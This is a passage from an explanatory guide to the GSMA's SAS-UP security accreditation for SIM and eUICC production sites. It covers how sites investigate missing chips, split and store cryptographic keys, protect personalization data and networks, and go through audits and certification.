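The GSMA requires the site to escalate such a discrepancy. It also requires records that make an investigation possible, though it doesn't prescribe the steps.

The site should first find out whether a chip is missing. Two people recount the good cards, the rejects and the blanks. They search the personalization machine and the bins, and recount any batch that was in the room at the same time, because a stray card would leave that batch with one too many. They also check the first count, since there may only ever have been 9,999 chips. A miscount is a less plausible explanation if two people counted the batch.

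If the chip is still missing, the site has to establish which one it was. The production log lists 52 rejects, so staff can compare it with the 51 in the bin and identify the missing card. In other cases they may have to check the good cards against the order. How serious the loss is depends on the state of the chip:

| The missing chip was | What a thief would have | What the site needs to establish |
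|---|---|---|
| An unused blank | A chip without secrets, but useful for a duplicate | Whether any machine loaded data into an extra chip |
| A good card | A working identity, not yet sold | Which identity, so that the operator can block it |
| A disabled reject | A dead card | Whether the log proves that the disabling succeeded |
| A reject that still works | Possibly the twin of a card about to ship | Whether the site has made the replacement, and where it is |

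The next task is to find out when it disappeared. It must have been between the last correct count and the first wrong one, so the site reviews the recordings and the access log for that interval. If the site counts often and destroys rejects weekly, the interval is short and the recordings still exist. If rejects pile up for four months, a site that keeps recordings for 90 days may already have deleted the ones it needs.

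Sometimes a site can't explain a discrepancy in its count. The GSMA then asks for a risk assessment, "appropriate action" and an entry in a register of unresolved discrepancies, so it accepts that a batch may close with a chip unaccounted for. If the missing item is a reject that may still work, it would be hard to justify doing less than telling the operator, withdrawing the identity and making a new card with fresh keys. According to Security Explorations' *GSMA Inquiry*, the GSMA told a security research firm in September 2024 that a site's incident process must include notifying outside parties that may have been affected by an incident there.

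The register is worth checking during an audit. Several entries from the same shift or machine may point to a thief or a faulty counter. An empty register at a busy factory could mean that control is excellent, or that staff change the numbers to make the counts match.

### Thefts that leave the count unchanged

Counting works well against the simplest theft, in which an employee pockets a finished card, a reject or a blank. It also catches someone who records a good card as a reject to steal it from the bin, provided two honest people count the rejects in the bin before they are destroyed.

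Counting is weaker against substitution, because an employee who takes one card and slips in another leaves the total at 10,000. To find the swap, the site would have to read the cards and compare their identifiers with the order. Counting also fails if both witnesses are involved in the theft, which is why the GSMA wants them to come from different departments.

Copying data doesn't affect the count. The insider whom Handschuh and colleagues described, who controls the personalization computer and keeps a copy of each key, removes nothing from the line. All 9,930 good cards reach the operator, the 52 rejects go into the shredder and the 18 blanks return to the store. The insider can later write the copied keys into chips bought elsewhere, which the site never counted. The cameras will have recorded only an employee sitting at a computer. In its list of threats, the GSMA attributes the creation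 of duplicates from reused data only to employees, and a site has to stop it in the systems that hold the data.

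## Protecting keys, personalization data and networks

Version 9.1 of the GSMA's FS.18 sets rules for the systems that hold keys and data, and for the people who run them. These rules are in chapters 6 (keys and certificates), 7 (personalization data), 10 (computers and networks) and 11 (personalization in two steps).

### Who may handle a key

Private keys are Class 1 assets, which a site must keep confidential, intact, authentic and available. Public keys are Class 2 assets. Anyone may read them, but the site must stop people from replacing them, because a thief who substitutes their own public key can decrypt the data that senders encrypt with it.

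The GSMA advises a site to appoint a key manager, who is responsible for all its cryptographic systems, and a deputy. They and the key custodians formally accept their duties, and the site vets them again periodically. Temporary staff should not do this work. The site must also document each key from generation to destruction, including who holds its components and what happens if someone compromises it. An auditor can compare the custodians named in this document with the people who attended recent key ceremonies.

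A key should appear in readable form only inside an HSM. Everywhere else it has to be encrypted or split into at least two components, each under one custodian's sole control. Staff should work on keys in a separate room within the high security area, with its own access log, intrusion detection and cameras.

The GSMA doesn't set key lengths or algorithms in FS.18. If a technical standard applies, such as the eSIM specifications, the site must follow it. Otherwise the site has to choose ones that suit the value of what the key protects and how long the key will be in use. A key for an electricity meter that will run for fifteen years needs stronger protection than one for a single delivery of files.

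### A transport key in three components

Suppose that a site and an operator share a transport key, under which the operator sends its subscriber keys. Anna, Ben and Carla, three custodians at the site, each hold one component, and the HSM combines the components by XOR. A real key would have 128 bits or more, but eight are enough to show what happens:

| | Value |
|---|---|
| Anna's component | 1011 0010 |
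| Ben's component | 0110 1001 |
| Carla's component | 0100 0111 |
| Transport key | 1001 1100 |

Each bit of the key is 1 if an odd number of the components have a 1 in that position.

If Anna is dishonest, she cannot learn anything about the key from her component alone, because any of the 256 possible keys could be the right one, depending on what Ben and Carla hold. If Anna and Ben conspire, they can combine their components into 1101 1011, but each of the 256 values that Carla might hold turns this into a different key. They still have 256 equally likely candidates, as many as an outsider has. This is true only if each component is random and independent of the others.

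With a real key, Anna and Ben could learn a little from the check value that the two companies compare. A check value of 24 bits, a common length, rules out all but about one in 17 million candidates. For a 128-bit key, that leaves about 2¹⁰⁴ candidates, far too many to try.

The GSMA asks for at least two components but doesn't name a splitting method in FS.18, and the method makes a large difference. Here are three ways to divide a 128-bit key among three people:

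| Method | One dishonest custodian learns | Two dishonest custodians learn | If one component is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of three full-length components | Nothing | Nothing | The other two cannot rebuild the key |
| Cutting the key into three pieces | About 43 bits | All but about 43 bits | Someone has to search for the missing piece |
| A threshold scheme, in which any two components rebuild the key | Nothing | The whole key | The other two can rebuild the key |

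Sites should avoid splitting a key by cutting it into pieces. If two dishonest custodians lack only a 42-bit piece, they have about 4.4 trillion candidates left. A computer that tests 100 million keys a second against an intercepted file could try them all in about twelve hours. An auditor should therefore ask how a site splits its keys as well as how many custodians it has.

Even with XOR, more people may be able to betray the key than it seems. When two companies exchange components by courier, each component has a holder at both ends. Three dishonest people can reconstruct the key if between them they have held all three components, even if one of them works for the operator. A site can also weaken the split by accident, for example if Ben, who holds one component, loads Anna's while she is on holiday and so sees two of the three.

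The custodians open the envelopes containing their components only in the ceremony room. The GSMA recommends dual control for all key management work at the site except loading and extracting components, presumably because a witness close enough to check the typing could read the component. The cameras should show who is at the keyboard, but not what they type.

A site should be able to demonstrate a key ceremony to the auditors, with test keys if necessary. The auditors check that staff follow the script, that dual control works, that no unauthorized person could see a key component, and that the log is correct. Test keys should never be on the same system as live keys, so a demonstration with test keys needs separate equipment. Keys for a pilot project count as live keys.

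### Storage, backup and destruction

The GSMA requires sites to generate and store the keys that protect Class 1 data in HSMs certified to level 3 of FIPS 140-2, a US government standard for cryptographic equipment. FIPS 140-2 has a successor, so a site buying an HSM should check which edition auditors now accept. The site shows auditors a copy of the certificate, which identifies the hardware and firmware, so they can compare it with the installed device. The site may customize an HSM as long as it doesn't alter the functions that generate keys, derive keys, produce random numbers or run the algorithms.

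An HSM used for EUM work should not be used for anything else. A company that also runs a profile server may use one HSM for both, but only if each has its own partition and master key and the two networks cannot connect through the device. The GSMA then notes the shared HSM on the site's certificate so that operators know it is shared.

Backups need at least as much protection as the original keys. Making a backup by hand should require two people, as should restoring one that a system made automatically. The GSMA advises certificate authorities, which include eUICC manufacturers, not to archive their private signing keys or deposit them with a third party.

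When a site retires a key, it has to destroy every copy so that none can be recovered. Copies in old backups are probably the hardest to find. An auditor can pick a retired key from the log and ask what happened to the HSM copy, the backups and the key components.

Under the GSMA (2024) rules for subscription management, companies that run profile servers may also keep their HSMs with a cloud provider. The GSMA has accredited Valid's site near Madrid to prepare profiles with both local and cloud hosting. In the GSMA's example division of work, the cloud provider installs and maintains the HSM, while the customer controls the firmware, user accounts, master key and key ceremony. When the customer gives up the HSM, the customer erases its contents, and the provider erases them again before offering the HSM to anyone else. The GSMA wrote these rules for SAS-SM, not for UICC production.

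### The EUM key at more than one site

A manufacturer may install the EUM key only at sites that the GSMA has agreed to and that have SAS certification with the right scope. It must get the GSMA's agreement before moving the key to another site. If the manufacturer fails to notify the GSMA, the auditors may record a non-conformity.

A manufacturer that uses one EUM key at several sites must put a single site in charge of it, and every transfer has to start there. The controlling site encrypts the EUM key under another key, the wrapping key, which needs the same protection as the EUM key itself. The GSMA lists three properties that the transfer should have:

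- Only the intended key management system at the destination can import the encrypted key.
- Nobody can re-encrypt it under a different wrapping key.
- After the import, the destination cannot export it again.

The GSMA prefers equipment that enforces these rules. If that isn't feasible, it may accept a procedure that requires several people, provided the site enforces and logs their involvement. If a manufacturer has moved the key without enough protection, the key may count as compromised even without any sign of theft, and the manufacturer may have to replace the certificate.

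A separate key for each site avoids most of this work, and the GSMA generally prefers it. Newer eSIM specifications allow a manufacturer to issue a subordinate certificate to each site, so the certificate shows where a chip's data came from. A manufacturer that shares a key between sites has to keep its own record of which site each chip came from for at least as long as the certificate is valid.

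### Encrypting and deleting personalization data

The GSMA expects a site to encrypt sensitive data whenever it stores, processes or sends it, except during steps that need the data in readable form, such as personalization. The site should then securely wipe the readable copy. It also has to consider unintended copies, such as temporary files and memory that the operating system writes to disk. Systems that encrypt data automatically as they process it are safer than procedures in which an employee opens a file of keys.

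When a customer insists on sending or receiving data insecurely, the supplier should tell the customer in writing that the method is unsuitable. This notice may protect the supplier in a dispute, but it does not make the keys more secure.

FS.18 requires a retention policy that the site monitors and enforces, but it doesn't set a period for production data. In separate guidance on exchanging credentials, the GSMA advises erasing this data within seven months. It also expects the site to have audit information on a batch's production history available for up to twelve months, subject to local law. The audit trail must not contain sensitive data, so a site can meet both periods by deleting the subscriber keys and keeping the record of who made the cards.

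### Where the random numbers come from

A site that generates subscriber keys must test its random number generator periodically and keep the results available. The GSMA accepts a generator that is certified to a recognized international standard or has passed recognized tests of randomness. The site must hold this evidence even if the generator is a sealed part of a purchased system that nobody there understands in detail.

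Statistical tests can miss a serious weakness. If software calculates all its keys from a 32-bit starting value, its output may look perfectly random, but a thief who knows the software can try all of the roughly 4.3 billion starting values. It is therefore at least as important to require the site to show that its data-generation software draws on the approved source.

The software often comes from a development team elsewhere, but the local site still has to make sure that somebody independent has checked it and that nobody has changed it since. Possible controls include limiting access to the folder where the software is stored and comparing its checksum each time it runs. An auditor can ask for the validation record of the version running that day.

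### A log that administrators cannot edit

A site should automatically record who did what at every step of data processing, when they did it and whether it succeeded. It should also record failed attempts to exceed access privileges. For UICCs, the GSMA requires these records to cover data generation, personalization, re-personalization, access to sensitive data and the production of output files.

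A database administrator can read or change a record without opening the production software, so that software's own logs are not enough. The GSMA asks sites to also log anything people do with operating system or database tools. Administrators may have access to sensitive data, but each use needs explicit authorization and an irreversible log entry. The data processing team should not be able to change or delete the logs.

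These measures make theft harder for the insider whom Handschuh and colleagues described, but don't remove the opportunity. The personalization machine has to handle each key in readable form, and if the insider controls the machine, its log may not record the theft. The site depends on keeping roles separate, so that the person who runs production cannot also install software on the machine or switch off its logging.

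### One record, one chip

The GSMA calls preventing duplicate production "a fundamental principle of SAS". It allows a duplicate only if the operator has explicitly requested and authorized it, and the copy doesn't break technical standards or undermine the eSIM system.

How a site prevents duplicates depends on how its machines receive data. Some production systems read it from files. An employee who copies such a file before the machine marks it as finished could run the copy and make duplicates, so the GSMA wants several layers of access control. It has found that single layers, such as software that hides the operating system's tools, often develop weaknesses.

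Other systems keep the records in a central database and mark each one as used when a machine loads it into a chip. Anyone who can reset a record from "produced" to "waiting" can get a second card with the same keys, so resetting a record requires two people, as do manual changes to production data.

A duplicate can also result from an honest mistake, for example when a company moves an urgent order to another factory while the first factory still has the data. The GSMA asks for extra controls where sites exchange data this way.

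Restoring a backup carries a similar risk. Suppose a site backs up its database at noon, when it has made 4,000 cards of an order, and the server fails at three o'clock, when it has made 7,000. The restored database shows 3,000 finished cards as still waiting, and if someone simply restarts the line, the machines will make them again. The GSMA therefore wants a procedure that restores production to the correct point. For instance, the site could update the database from the machines' logs and have two people check the result before work resumes. An auditor can ask to see this done in one of the site's restore tests.

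### Separating the production network

A site must keep the systems that process sensitive data on separate networks from insecure ones, such as the office network. It can separate them physically or with firewalls. The GSMA doesn't want direct connections from the secure network to a customer or any other outside party, even through a firewall. Files instead go through a buffer network called a demilitarized zone (DMZ).

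Connections across the firewall should start from the secure side. For example, an operator uploads an order to a transfer server in the DMZ, and the data-generation system inside the secure network connects to that server and fetches the file. That way, someone who takes over the transfer server can't simply use it to reach the production systems.

One physical server should not run virtual machines for networks of different security levels. A site that both makes eUICCs and runs a profile server should keep the networks for the two activities apart and treat a link between them as an external connection. Cameras, door readers and alarms that use computer networks also need IT security controls.

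The site should have a policy that lists, in plain business terms, each connection the firewall allows and the reason for it. Someone independent of the network and firewall administrators should authorize changes to the policy. Even an authorized administrator should not be able to change the firewall alone and unnoticed. The GSMA suggests dual control for every change, or an automatic alert to an independent person. An auditor can pick a rule from the running firewall, look for it in the policy, and ask who approved it.

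The guidelines suggest how often the routine work should happen:

| Task | Interval |
|---|---|
| Reviewing firewall logs and security logs | Regularly, for example weekly |
| Scanning for vulnerabilities | Monthly, and after each major change |
| Fixing a critical vulnerability in a system that faces the outside | At once, for example within 7 days |
| Fixing a critical vulnerability inside the secure network | For example within 30 days |
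| Penetration testing | At least once or twice a year, or after significant changes |
| Testing whether backups can be restored | Typically once or twice a year |

The longer period for systems inside the network makes sense against outsiders, who first have to get past the firewall. The firewall gives less protection against employees, who are already inside the network.

Production machines can be difficult to update, and some cannot run anti-virus software, so the site should isolate them and scan all data and software before sending anything to them. The site should not normally use systems that the vendor no longer supports.

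The site should also separate people's duties. Those who handle production data should not administer the systems, and administrators should not review the logs. The site should keep a list of authorized accounts outside the systems and compare it with the accounts that exist, which can reveal any created without permission. Some sites split a password between two employees. They need to decide whether both must stay for the whole session or only for the login, and can check the camera recordings against the log to see whether both were there.

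### Working on the site's systems from elsewhere

Many companies run their sites' networks from a central office. The GSMA sets conditions for remote access according to what the user can do:

| Type of access | Example | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only monitoring | Seeing whether a server is running | Through the DMZ, with no view of Class 1 data or firewall rules |
| Starting a predefined service | Triggering a data processing job | Through the DMZ, with no view of sensitive data and no key management |
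| Interactive or administrative access | Configuring a firewall or a personalization system | From a controlled room with at least the same security as the target system |

Someone with interactive access can do almost as much as an employee sitting at the machine, so the room they work from usually needs its own SAS audit. If an equipment supplier needs such access for maintenance, the site should declare it before the audit, and the supplier will normally need an audit too.

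The remote workstation must belong to the audited company and have the latest security patches. The user connects through an encrypted channel to a jump host, a computer that checks the user's identity and allows connections only to specified systems. Users connecting from outside the site need more than a password to log in.

Under SAS-SM, auditors may accept temporary access from a less secure place if an employee in the certified environment watches the session live and can end it. SAS-UP has no such exception. Auditors can also reject a risk that the company's management has accepted, because a break-in could harm operators and other users of eSIM who had no say in the decision.

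### Two-step personalization of an integrated eUICC

All these rules assume that chips receive their secrets at a secure site. This is difficult to arrange for an integrated eUICC, because one company may make the system-on-chip while another writes the SIM operating system and never has the chip in its factory. The GSMA added guidelines for splitting the work in June 2019, with an employee of the chip designer Qualcomm among the editors. In October 2022 it extended the process to all types of eUICC. The integrated eUICC is the closest thing the scheme covers to a large processor that carries a device identity key.

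The hardware security credentials that the chip receives in the first step are secrets unique to it, and they control who can load data into it later. The operating system credentials, which follow in the second step, include the keys with which the chip will identify itself to download servers. The GSMA allows a different company to carry out each step but doesn't assign the steps to particular kinds of company. A typical division would look like this:

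| Task | Who would normally do it | What it passes on | Requirements in FS.18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate the hardware credentials | The chip maker | Credentials, to the line where the chips are | 11.2: an HSM at FIPS 140-2 level 3; a secure exchange if the line is in another facility |
| Write them into the chip | The chip maker or its testing firm | The chip, to the device factory; the data needed to authenticate it, to the eUICC manufacturer | 11.3: only once in the life of the device |
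| Generate the operating system credentials | The eUICC manufacturer | Credentials, to the loading system | 11.4: an HSM at the same level; chapter 6 for the EUM key |
| Load them into the chip | The eUICC manufacturer, possibly from a distance | Credentials, to one authenticated chip | 11.5: a secure channel, and protected storage in the chip |

For eUICCs, both steps need SAS-UP accreditation. All four tasks must also meet chapter 7's requirements on random numbers, audit trails and access to data. The two-step rules don't apply if the whole process takes place in the eUICC manufacturer's own secure environment.

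The loading session is the most delicate part. The chip, which may already be in a half-built phone, uses its hardware credentials to prove to the loading system that it is genuine. The loading system proves to the chip that it is authorized to load data. They set up an encrypted channel, which carries the operating system credentials to a predetermined secure location in the chip. GSMA also classes as sensitive the information that passes between the chip's operating system and its maker.

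Each property of the channel prevents a different attack. Authenticating the chip prevents an impostor from collecting the credentials, and authenticating the loading system prevents a thief from installing their own credentials in a genuine chip. Encryption keeps the device factory from reading the data. Replay protection stops someone who has recorded a session from playing it back to the chip later.

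The rule that the first step can happen only once is just as important. If a worker in the device factory could repeat it, they could replace the chip's unknown secret with one they chose and then answer the loading system in the chip's place.

With this arrangement, the device factory never needs to handle a secret, but the second step is only as secure as the first. A thief who copies a chip's hardware credentials at the testing firm can impersonate that chip and receive its operating system credentials in readable form. The risk also depends on what the chip maker passes to the eUICC manufacturer, a choice the GSMA leaves open. If they share a secret key for each chip, both companies hold a database of keys that a thief could use. If each chip has a key pair, the chip maker needs to pass on only the public key.

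Duplicates are harder to control as well, because nobody at the loading site can count the chips or collect the rejects. The GSMA requires each step to use its data only once, so the loading system needs a reliable record of which chip received which credentials. If the connection breaks near the end of a session, the system may have no confirmation that the chip stored the data. It can safely send the same credentials to that chip again, but if it sends them to the next chip on the line, two eUICCs may have the same identity.

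The eUICC manufacturer must load credentials only into chips that went through an accredited first step. The GSMA accepts cryptographic means and legal obligations as evidence. If the chip maker signed each chip's public key, the loading system could check the origin of every chip. A contract requiring the chip maker to use accredited sites is weaker, because it can't stop a false chip from connecting.

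SAS-UP auditors don't test the chip itself. The companies have to use evidence from product tests to show that the channel starts in a certified part of the hardware and that the whole arrangement is secure. The GSMA refers them to the requirements for loading software in a Common Criteria protection profile, a standard set of security requirements for smart-card chips. An auditor can check that the evidence covers the chip version the factory uses, but has to rely on the product's evaluators to determine whether the chip protects its secret data.

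## Going through a GSMA audit and keeping the certificate

To get SAS-UP accreditation, a site applies to the GSMA, pays in advance for an audit and hosts two auditors for four or five days. The auditors decide before they leave whether the site has passed. The GSMA describes the procedure in FS.05. Version 10.0 dates from February 2023, and applicants should check whether a later version has replaced it. Companies that run profile servers have a separate document, FS.09, which the GSMA (2023) reissued that December.

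### Booking the audit

The site fills in an application form listing the activities it wants on its certificate. If it applies three months ahead, the GSMA tries to schedule the audit within four weeks of the requested dates. With only one month's notice, the GSMA tries to schedule it within eight weeks. The site is responsible for having its certificate in time for a particular contract, and may need to apply nearly eight months before the deadline. That allows for three months' notice, a four-week delay, three months to fix whatever the auditors object to and three weeks to issue the certificate.

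The site signs a standard agreement with the GSMA and pays it for the audit, and the GSMA pays the companies that employ the auditors. The cost depends mainly on how long the audit takes. A site that both generates data for eUICCs and personalizes them normally needs ten person-days, which is five days with two auditors. The same work on conventional UICCs needs eight. A site that only generates data needs seven person-days for eUICCs and five for UICCs. Travel costs extra, but sites can share that cost when the auditors visit several on one long trip. A site that cancels with less than fourteen business days' notice pays a fee.

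### Two auditors with different employers

The GSMA chooses two auditing companies by competitive tender, and each sends one auditor. Mobile operators that don't sell anything within the scheme's scope help judge the bids. The GSMA names the companies as FML and ChaseWaterford on a 2025 certificate for the SIM maker Trasna in Dubai. SAS-SM uses a different pair, NCC Group and SRC, which signed the GSMA certificate for Valid's site near Madrid.

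This arrangement protects the auditors' independence. A site can't pick its auditors or threaten to take its business to a more lenient firm, and an auditor tempted to overlook a fault has to persuade a colleague who works for a different employer. On some audits, another SAS auditor observes, at no charge to the site, to help keep standards consistent, but doesn't help write the report.

The rule on consultancy is weaker. An auditing company may audit a site it used to advise, as long as the GSMA knows beforehand and the company sends different people. The auditor may then have to judge controls that a colleague recommended, and a bad result would embarrass their company. The main safeguard is the second auditor, who comes from a different company. A concerned buyer can ask the site whether it has ever hired either company as a consultant.

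The auditing companies also help write the rules they apply, through their representatives on the committee that maintains FS.05 and the security requirements. An FML employee edited the 2007 version of FS.05 and signed Trasna's certificate as lead auditor in 2025. Auditors who have worked in the scheme for eighteen years are hard to fool, but they may be the least likely to notice if it has always neglected some subject.

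### An order from the auditors

If the site generates data, the auditors may place a test order before they arrive. The GSMA suggests starting four weeks ahead. Two weeks before the audit, the auditors and the site exchange transport keys, using the method that the site recommends to its customers. A week later, the auditors send two input files. The site processes the first and returns the output file, but leaves the second unprocessed so that the auditors can watch the whole process during their visit. They also review the site's logs of the key exchange and the processing of the first file.

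The test uses invented data, so the auditors don't need to handle any real subscriber's keys. The auditors can check whether the site protects the output file as its procedures require.

However, the site knows which order comes from the auditors, and it selects the customer configuration they will see. The GSMA asks for a configuration typical of current production, so the test may not reveal that one operator has insisted on a less secure way of exchanging files. The GSMA also rules out deliberate intrusion, so the test doesn't show how well the systems would resist an attacker.

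### Four days on site

The GSMA publishes a sample agenda for a four-day audit:

| Day | Morning | Afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Introduction, security documents, staff training | IT policy and networks |
| 2 | IT systems, key management | Data processing |
| 3 | Production, human resources | Physical security |
| 4 | Physical security, risk assessment, business continuity | Internal audits, closing meeting |

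For most subjects, the auditors first discuss the controls in a meeting room and then check them where the work takes place. On the physical security tour, they test alarm sensors and emergency exits. If the site can show them the alarm console by video during these tests, they don't have to walk back to the control room after each one. The auditors choose which employees' files to see and expect training records for the past two years.

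The audit is in English. The site must have printed English copies of its main documents ready for each auditor, and interpreters for staff who don't speak English well. Without these copies, the auditors may not be able to assess the documents, and may recommend a longer audit next time at the site's expense.

Some sites have security controls that are run from another country. According to GSMA's *SAS UP Certificate Idemia Germany GmbH Flintbek Germany 0925 3* (2025), Idemia monitors the physical security systems of its Flintbek site from Riga. An auditor in Flintbek can set off an alarm but can't see how staff in Riga respond. If a supporting site such as Riga loses its certification, the GSMA may withdraw the certificate of every site that depends on it.

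A certificate applies only to the premises in its scope. The GSMA limits Trasna's certificate to one address in Dubai Production City, D67, and excludes three other Trasna premises there by number. The certificate gives customers no assurance about what happens to their cards at those three premises.

### Three questions about each control

The auditors ask whether a control meets the requirements, whether staff really apply it, and whether they have done so for long enough to be trusted. The GSMA calls these compliance, consistency and confidence. Take the rule that two people must authorize each remake of a spoiled card:

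| | What the auditors want to know | How they might check the rule on remakes | What a poor result looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Has the site defined and introduced a control that meets the requirement? | Read the procedure and interview the production manager | The procedure is missing, brand new or contradicts another document |
| Consistency | Do staff understand the control and work that way? | Ask a machine operator to explain a remake, then watch one | The operator can't explain it, or samples often contain errors |
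| Confidence | Has the control worked over a long period, and does the site check it? | Look for two names against each remake in old logs, and read internal audit reports | There are no records from before the audit, or internal audits are rare |

Some kinds of evidence cover only certain subjects. Camera recordings can show whether two people attended the destruction of rejects last month, but they don't help an auditor judge a risk assessment.

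The auditors then grade each part of the report:

- **C** (compliant) means that the site meets the standard to an acceptable level.
- **C-** (substantially compliant) means that the site only just meets it. The auditors state what should improve, and they will expect to see the improvement at the next audit.
- **NC** (non-compliant) means that the site doesn't meet it and has to correct the problem.

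A poor result on any one of the three questions leads to an NC. A site with an excellent written procedure for remakes still gets an NC if the night shift ignores it. Strong physical security can't make up for weak key management either. The GSMA's sample report has 54 subsections, and a single NC blocks certification until the site fixes it.

A C- doesn't prevent certification, and the certificate doesn't show grades, so a site that got a C throughout receives the same certificate as one that got a C- in twenty places. The full report shows the difference. The GSMA doesn't give the report to customers, but the site may, as long as it doesn't misrepresent the result. A buyer placing a large order should ask the site for the report, then ask what it has done about each C-.

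### Putting an NC right

The auditors normally finish the report on site and hand it over at the closing meeting. If it contains an NC, they also state whether they will check the fix in a repeat on-site audit or by reviewing evidence remotely. The site has three months either way. Before a repeat audit, it must also certify that nothing else has changed in a way that affects security.

For a repeat audit, the site pays the daily rate for each auditor. For a remote review, the GSMA estimates the work in units:

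units = 1 for administration + 1 for each minor item + 4 for each major item

An item is minor if a photograph or a corrected document can prove the repair, and major if the auditors have to study several documents or a redesigned process. Up to three units are free. Four to six are charged at half a day per auditor, and more than six at a full day per auditor.

Suppose a site has to correct its visitor form, turn a camera that points the wrong way and redesign its procedure for remakes. The first two items are minor and the last is major:

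1 + 2 + 4 = 7 units

The site pays for a full day from each of the two auditors. Without the camera, the total would have been six units and the charge would have been half as much. The two minor items alone would have come to three units, for which there is no charge.

### Certificate and appeal

The GSMA had a separate certification body until 2018, when it gave the auditors the decision on whether to certify a site. GSMA staff still check that the audit followed the procedure and that the report meets their quality requirements. They issue the certificate within fifteen business days of a successful audit.

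If a site disagrees with the decision, or with the length of its certificate, it can appeal within twenty business days. The case goes to two auditors from the companies that work for the other scheme, so a SAS-UP site would currently expect auditors from NCC Group and SRC. They read the report and talk to both sides but should not need to visit. The GSMA aims for a ruling within another twenty business days, and the ruling is final. If the appeal changes the certification decision, the GSMA pays for it. Otherwise the site pays, on the same principles as for a remote review.

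Only the site can appeal, so the appeals process corrects just those decisions that were too strict. An operator that thinks the auditors were too lenient has no equivalent procedure and may never see the report, but the GSMA can detect leniency through its quality checks and observers.

### The first years of a new eUICC site

A new site has no production records, so it can't answer the question about confidence. It can apply for a full audit after four to six weeks of production. If its customers want a certificate before they place orders, it needs the provisional route, which involves what the GSMA calls a dry audit before live production starts and a wet audit afterwards.

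A hypothetical site applies in early October 2026 and has its dry audit from 11 to 14 January 2027. By then it must have run at least one realistic test batch, which for mass production means thousands of chips. The auditors may ask it to run another batch while they watch. FS.05 allows four days for a dry audit, one less than usual for a full audit of a site that generates and loads eUICC data, perhaps because the site has no live production records to sample.

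The site passes on 14 January and gets a nine-month provisional certificate, valid until 14 October. (If it had failed and passed a repeat audit in April, the nine months would have started in April.) It can now complete the other steps towards its EUM certificate and look for orders. Live production starts on 1 June.

The two-day wet audit can take place once the site has been in continuous live production for six weeks, so the earliest possible dates are 13 and 14 July. The latest are 13 and 14 October, and only if production has started by 1 September. A site should apply about three months ahead, so one that waits until it has orders before booking could easily run out of time.

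Using the whole nine months is also risky. Suppose the wet audit takes place on 6 and 7 September and the auditors find an NC. The site has three months to correct it, but its provisional certificate ends on 14 October, so it may have no valid certificate for several weeks. An audit in mid-July would have left the full three months before the certificate ended.

If the site passes in September, it receives a full certificate, normally for one year. FS.05 gives two different starting points for that year:

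| Where FS.05 says it | Start of the year | End of the certificate in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Section 5.1.1 | The successful dry audit, 14 January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Section 5.1.3 | The end of the first wet audit, 7 September 2027 | September 2028 |

If the earlier date applies, the certificate would have only four months left when the site received it. The GSMA also guarantees sites without an existing valid certificate at least seven months from the month of issue. If that rule applies here, it would extend the January date to April. The later date more likely applies, since the GSMA lengthened the period after provisional certification in 2015, according to the change log. A site should confirm the date before promising anything to a customer.

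A site whose certificate runs to September 2028, for example, can start the renewal process up to three months earlier, in June. If it passes before the old certificate expires, the new one starts on the expiry date and normally lasts two years, until September 2030. The site therefore loses no certificate time by holding the audit in June, and it has the summer to correct an NC. If it waits until September, one NC could leave it without a certificate.

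The auditors can shorten these periods if the site is planning major changes, relies heavily on systems it has only just introduced or keeps letting its controls slip between audits. They can also give a new site a two-year certificate immediately if it performs exceptionally well.

### Five days in two years

Once the site is on a two-year cycle, the auditors see it at work for five days out of 730:

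5 ÷ 730 ≈ 0.7%

The auditors know about the other 99.3% only from records, interviews and the site's own audits. The GSMA's FS.05 does not provide for unannounced visits. The auditors agree the dates with the site and normally settle a provisional agenda at least a week before they travel. A sensible manager will use that time to check the locks and put the best people on shift.

A site finds it harder to falsify its past records. If the log shows that two people destroyed a box of rejects on a given day, the door system should show both of them in the room and the camera footage should show them at the shredder. To fake this convincingly, somebody would have to alter all three systems.

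But the records don't all go back two years. Camera footage kept for 90 days covers about 12% of that period, and the auditors have time to watch only a tiny part of it. Batch histories may go back only twelve months. If a site became careless soon after one audit and improved a year before the next, the auditors might find little evidence of the lapse.

Sampling also works better against bad habits than against rare events. Suppose that the auditors check 20 remakes from the past year at random, and that 10% of all remakes lacked a second signature. The chance that they find at least one is

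1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

If only 1% lacked the signature, it falls to

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

A sample of this size will probably miss an employee who makes one illicit duplicate a year. The site's internal auditors are there all year and can check many more records, so the GSMA auditors look closely at how well the internal audits work.

### Changes that the GSMA wants to hear about

A certified site must tell the GSMA about any major change that it plans within the area the auditors examined. The GSMA can then ask for another audit, which the site has to host within three months. FS.05 includes examples on both sides of the line:

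| Change | Does the site report it? |
|---|---|
| One person instead of two for a sensitive task | Yes |
| Dropping a count of chips, or a screening step for new employees | Yes |
| Less frequent vulnerability scans, risk assessments or training | Yes |
| A change in who is responsible for security | Yes |
| Moving a sensitive process, or enlarging the room it takes place in | Yes |
| A new design for the production network | Yes |
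| Sale of the site | Yes |
| A new firewall with exactly the same rules | Not normally |
| Moving machines around in a certified workshop, with equally good camera coverage | Not normally |

An eUICC manufacturer has further reporting duties because of its EUM key. It must report the revocation of any live EUM certificate, even one from outside the GSMA's system. It must report moving a GSMA EUM key, even to another HSM at the same site. It must also report every security incident involving the management of such keys or certificates.

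The examples for other sites are all changes, not incidents. For a site that makes only conventional SIMs, FS.05 doesn't list missing or stolen cards as something to report to the GSMA, so a customer should put incident reporting into its own contract.

Sites must report changes, but the GSMA relies on them to do so honestly. If a site doesn't report a change, the GSMA will probably find out only at the next audit, which may be almost two years away.

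The GSMA's public list of certified sites gives the year each site was first certified. A site can regain certification after a lapse, but under the rules in GSMA's *First Certified Date on SAS Certified Sites List*, a lapse of more than three months normally resets this date. A change of owner doesn't reset it, as long as the site goes through the audits it needs to stay certified. Neither does a move to a nearby building, if the staff, processes and policies remain much the same.

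### Audits by video

The pandemic stopped the auditors from travelling, and the GSMA introduced three substitutes. GSMA's *SAS-UP Covid-19 Methodology Variations* (2023) describes them:

- **Temporary extension.** A site whose renewal audit couldn't take place could have its certificate extended by six months at a time. Each auditor spent about six hours on the case, including preparation, a video presentation by the site, a review of its documents and a discussion.
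- **Hybrid audit.** The auditors dealt with documents and interviews by video, then made a shorter visit to test the controls.
- **Remote audit.** Eligible sites could receive an initial certificate after an audit by video. The auditors visited later to complete the process.

GSMA's *SAS-SM Covid-19 Methodology Variations* (2021) provided for temporary extensions at subscription management sites too, including those with only provisional certificates.

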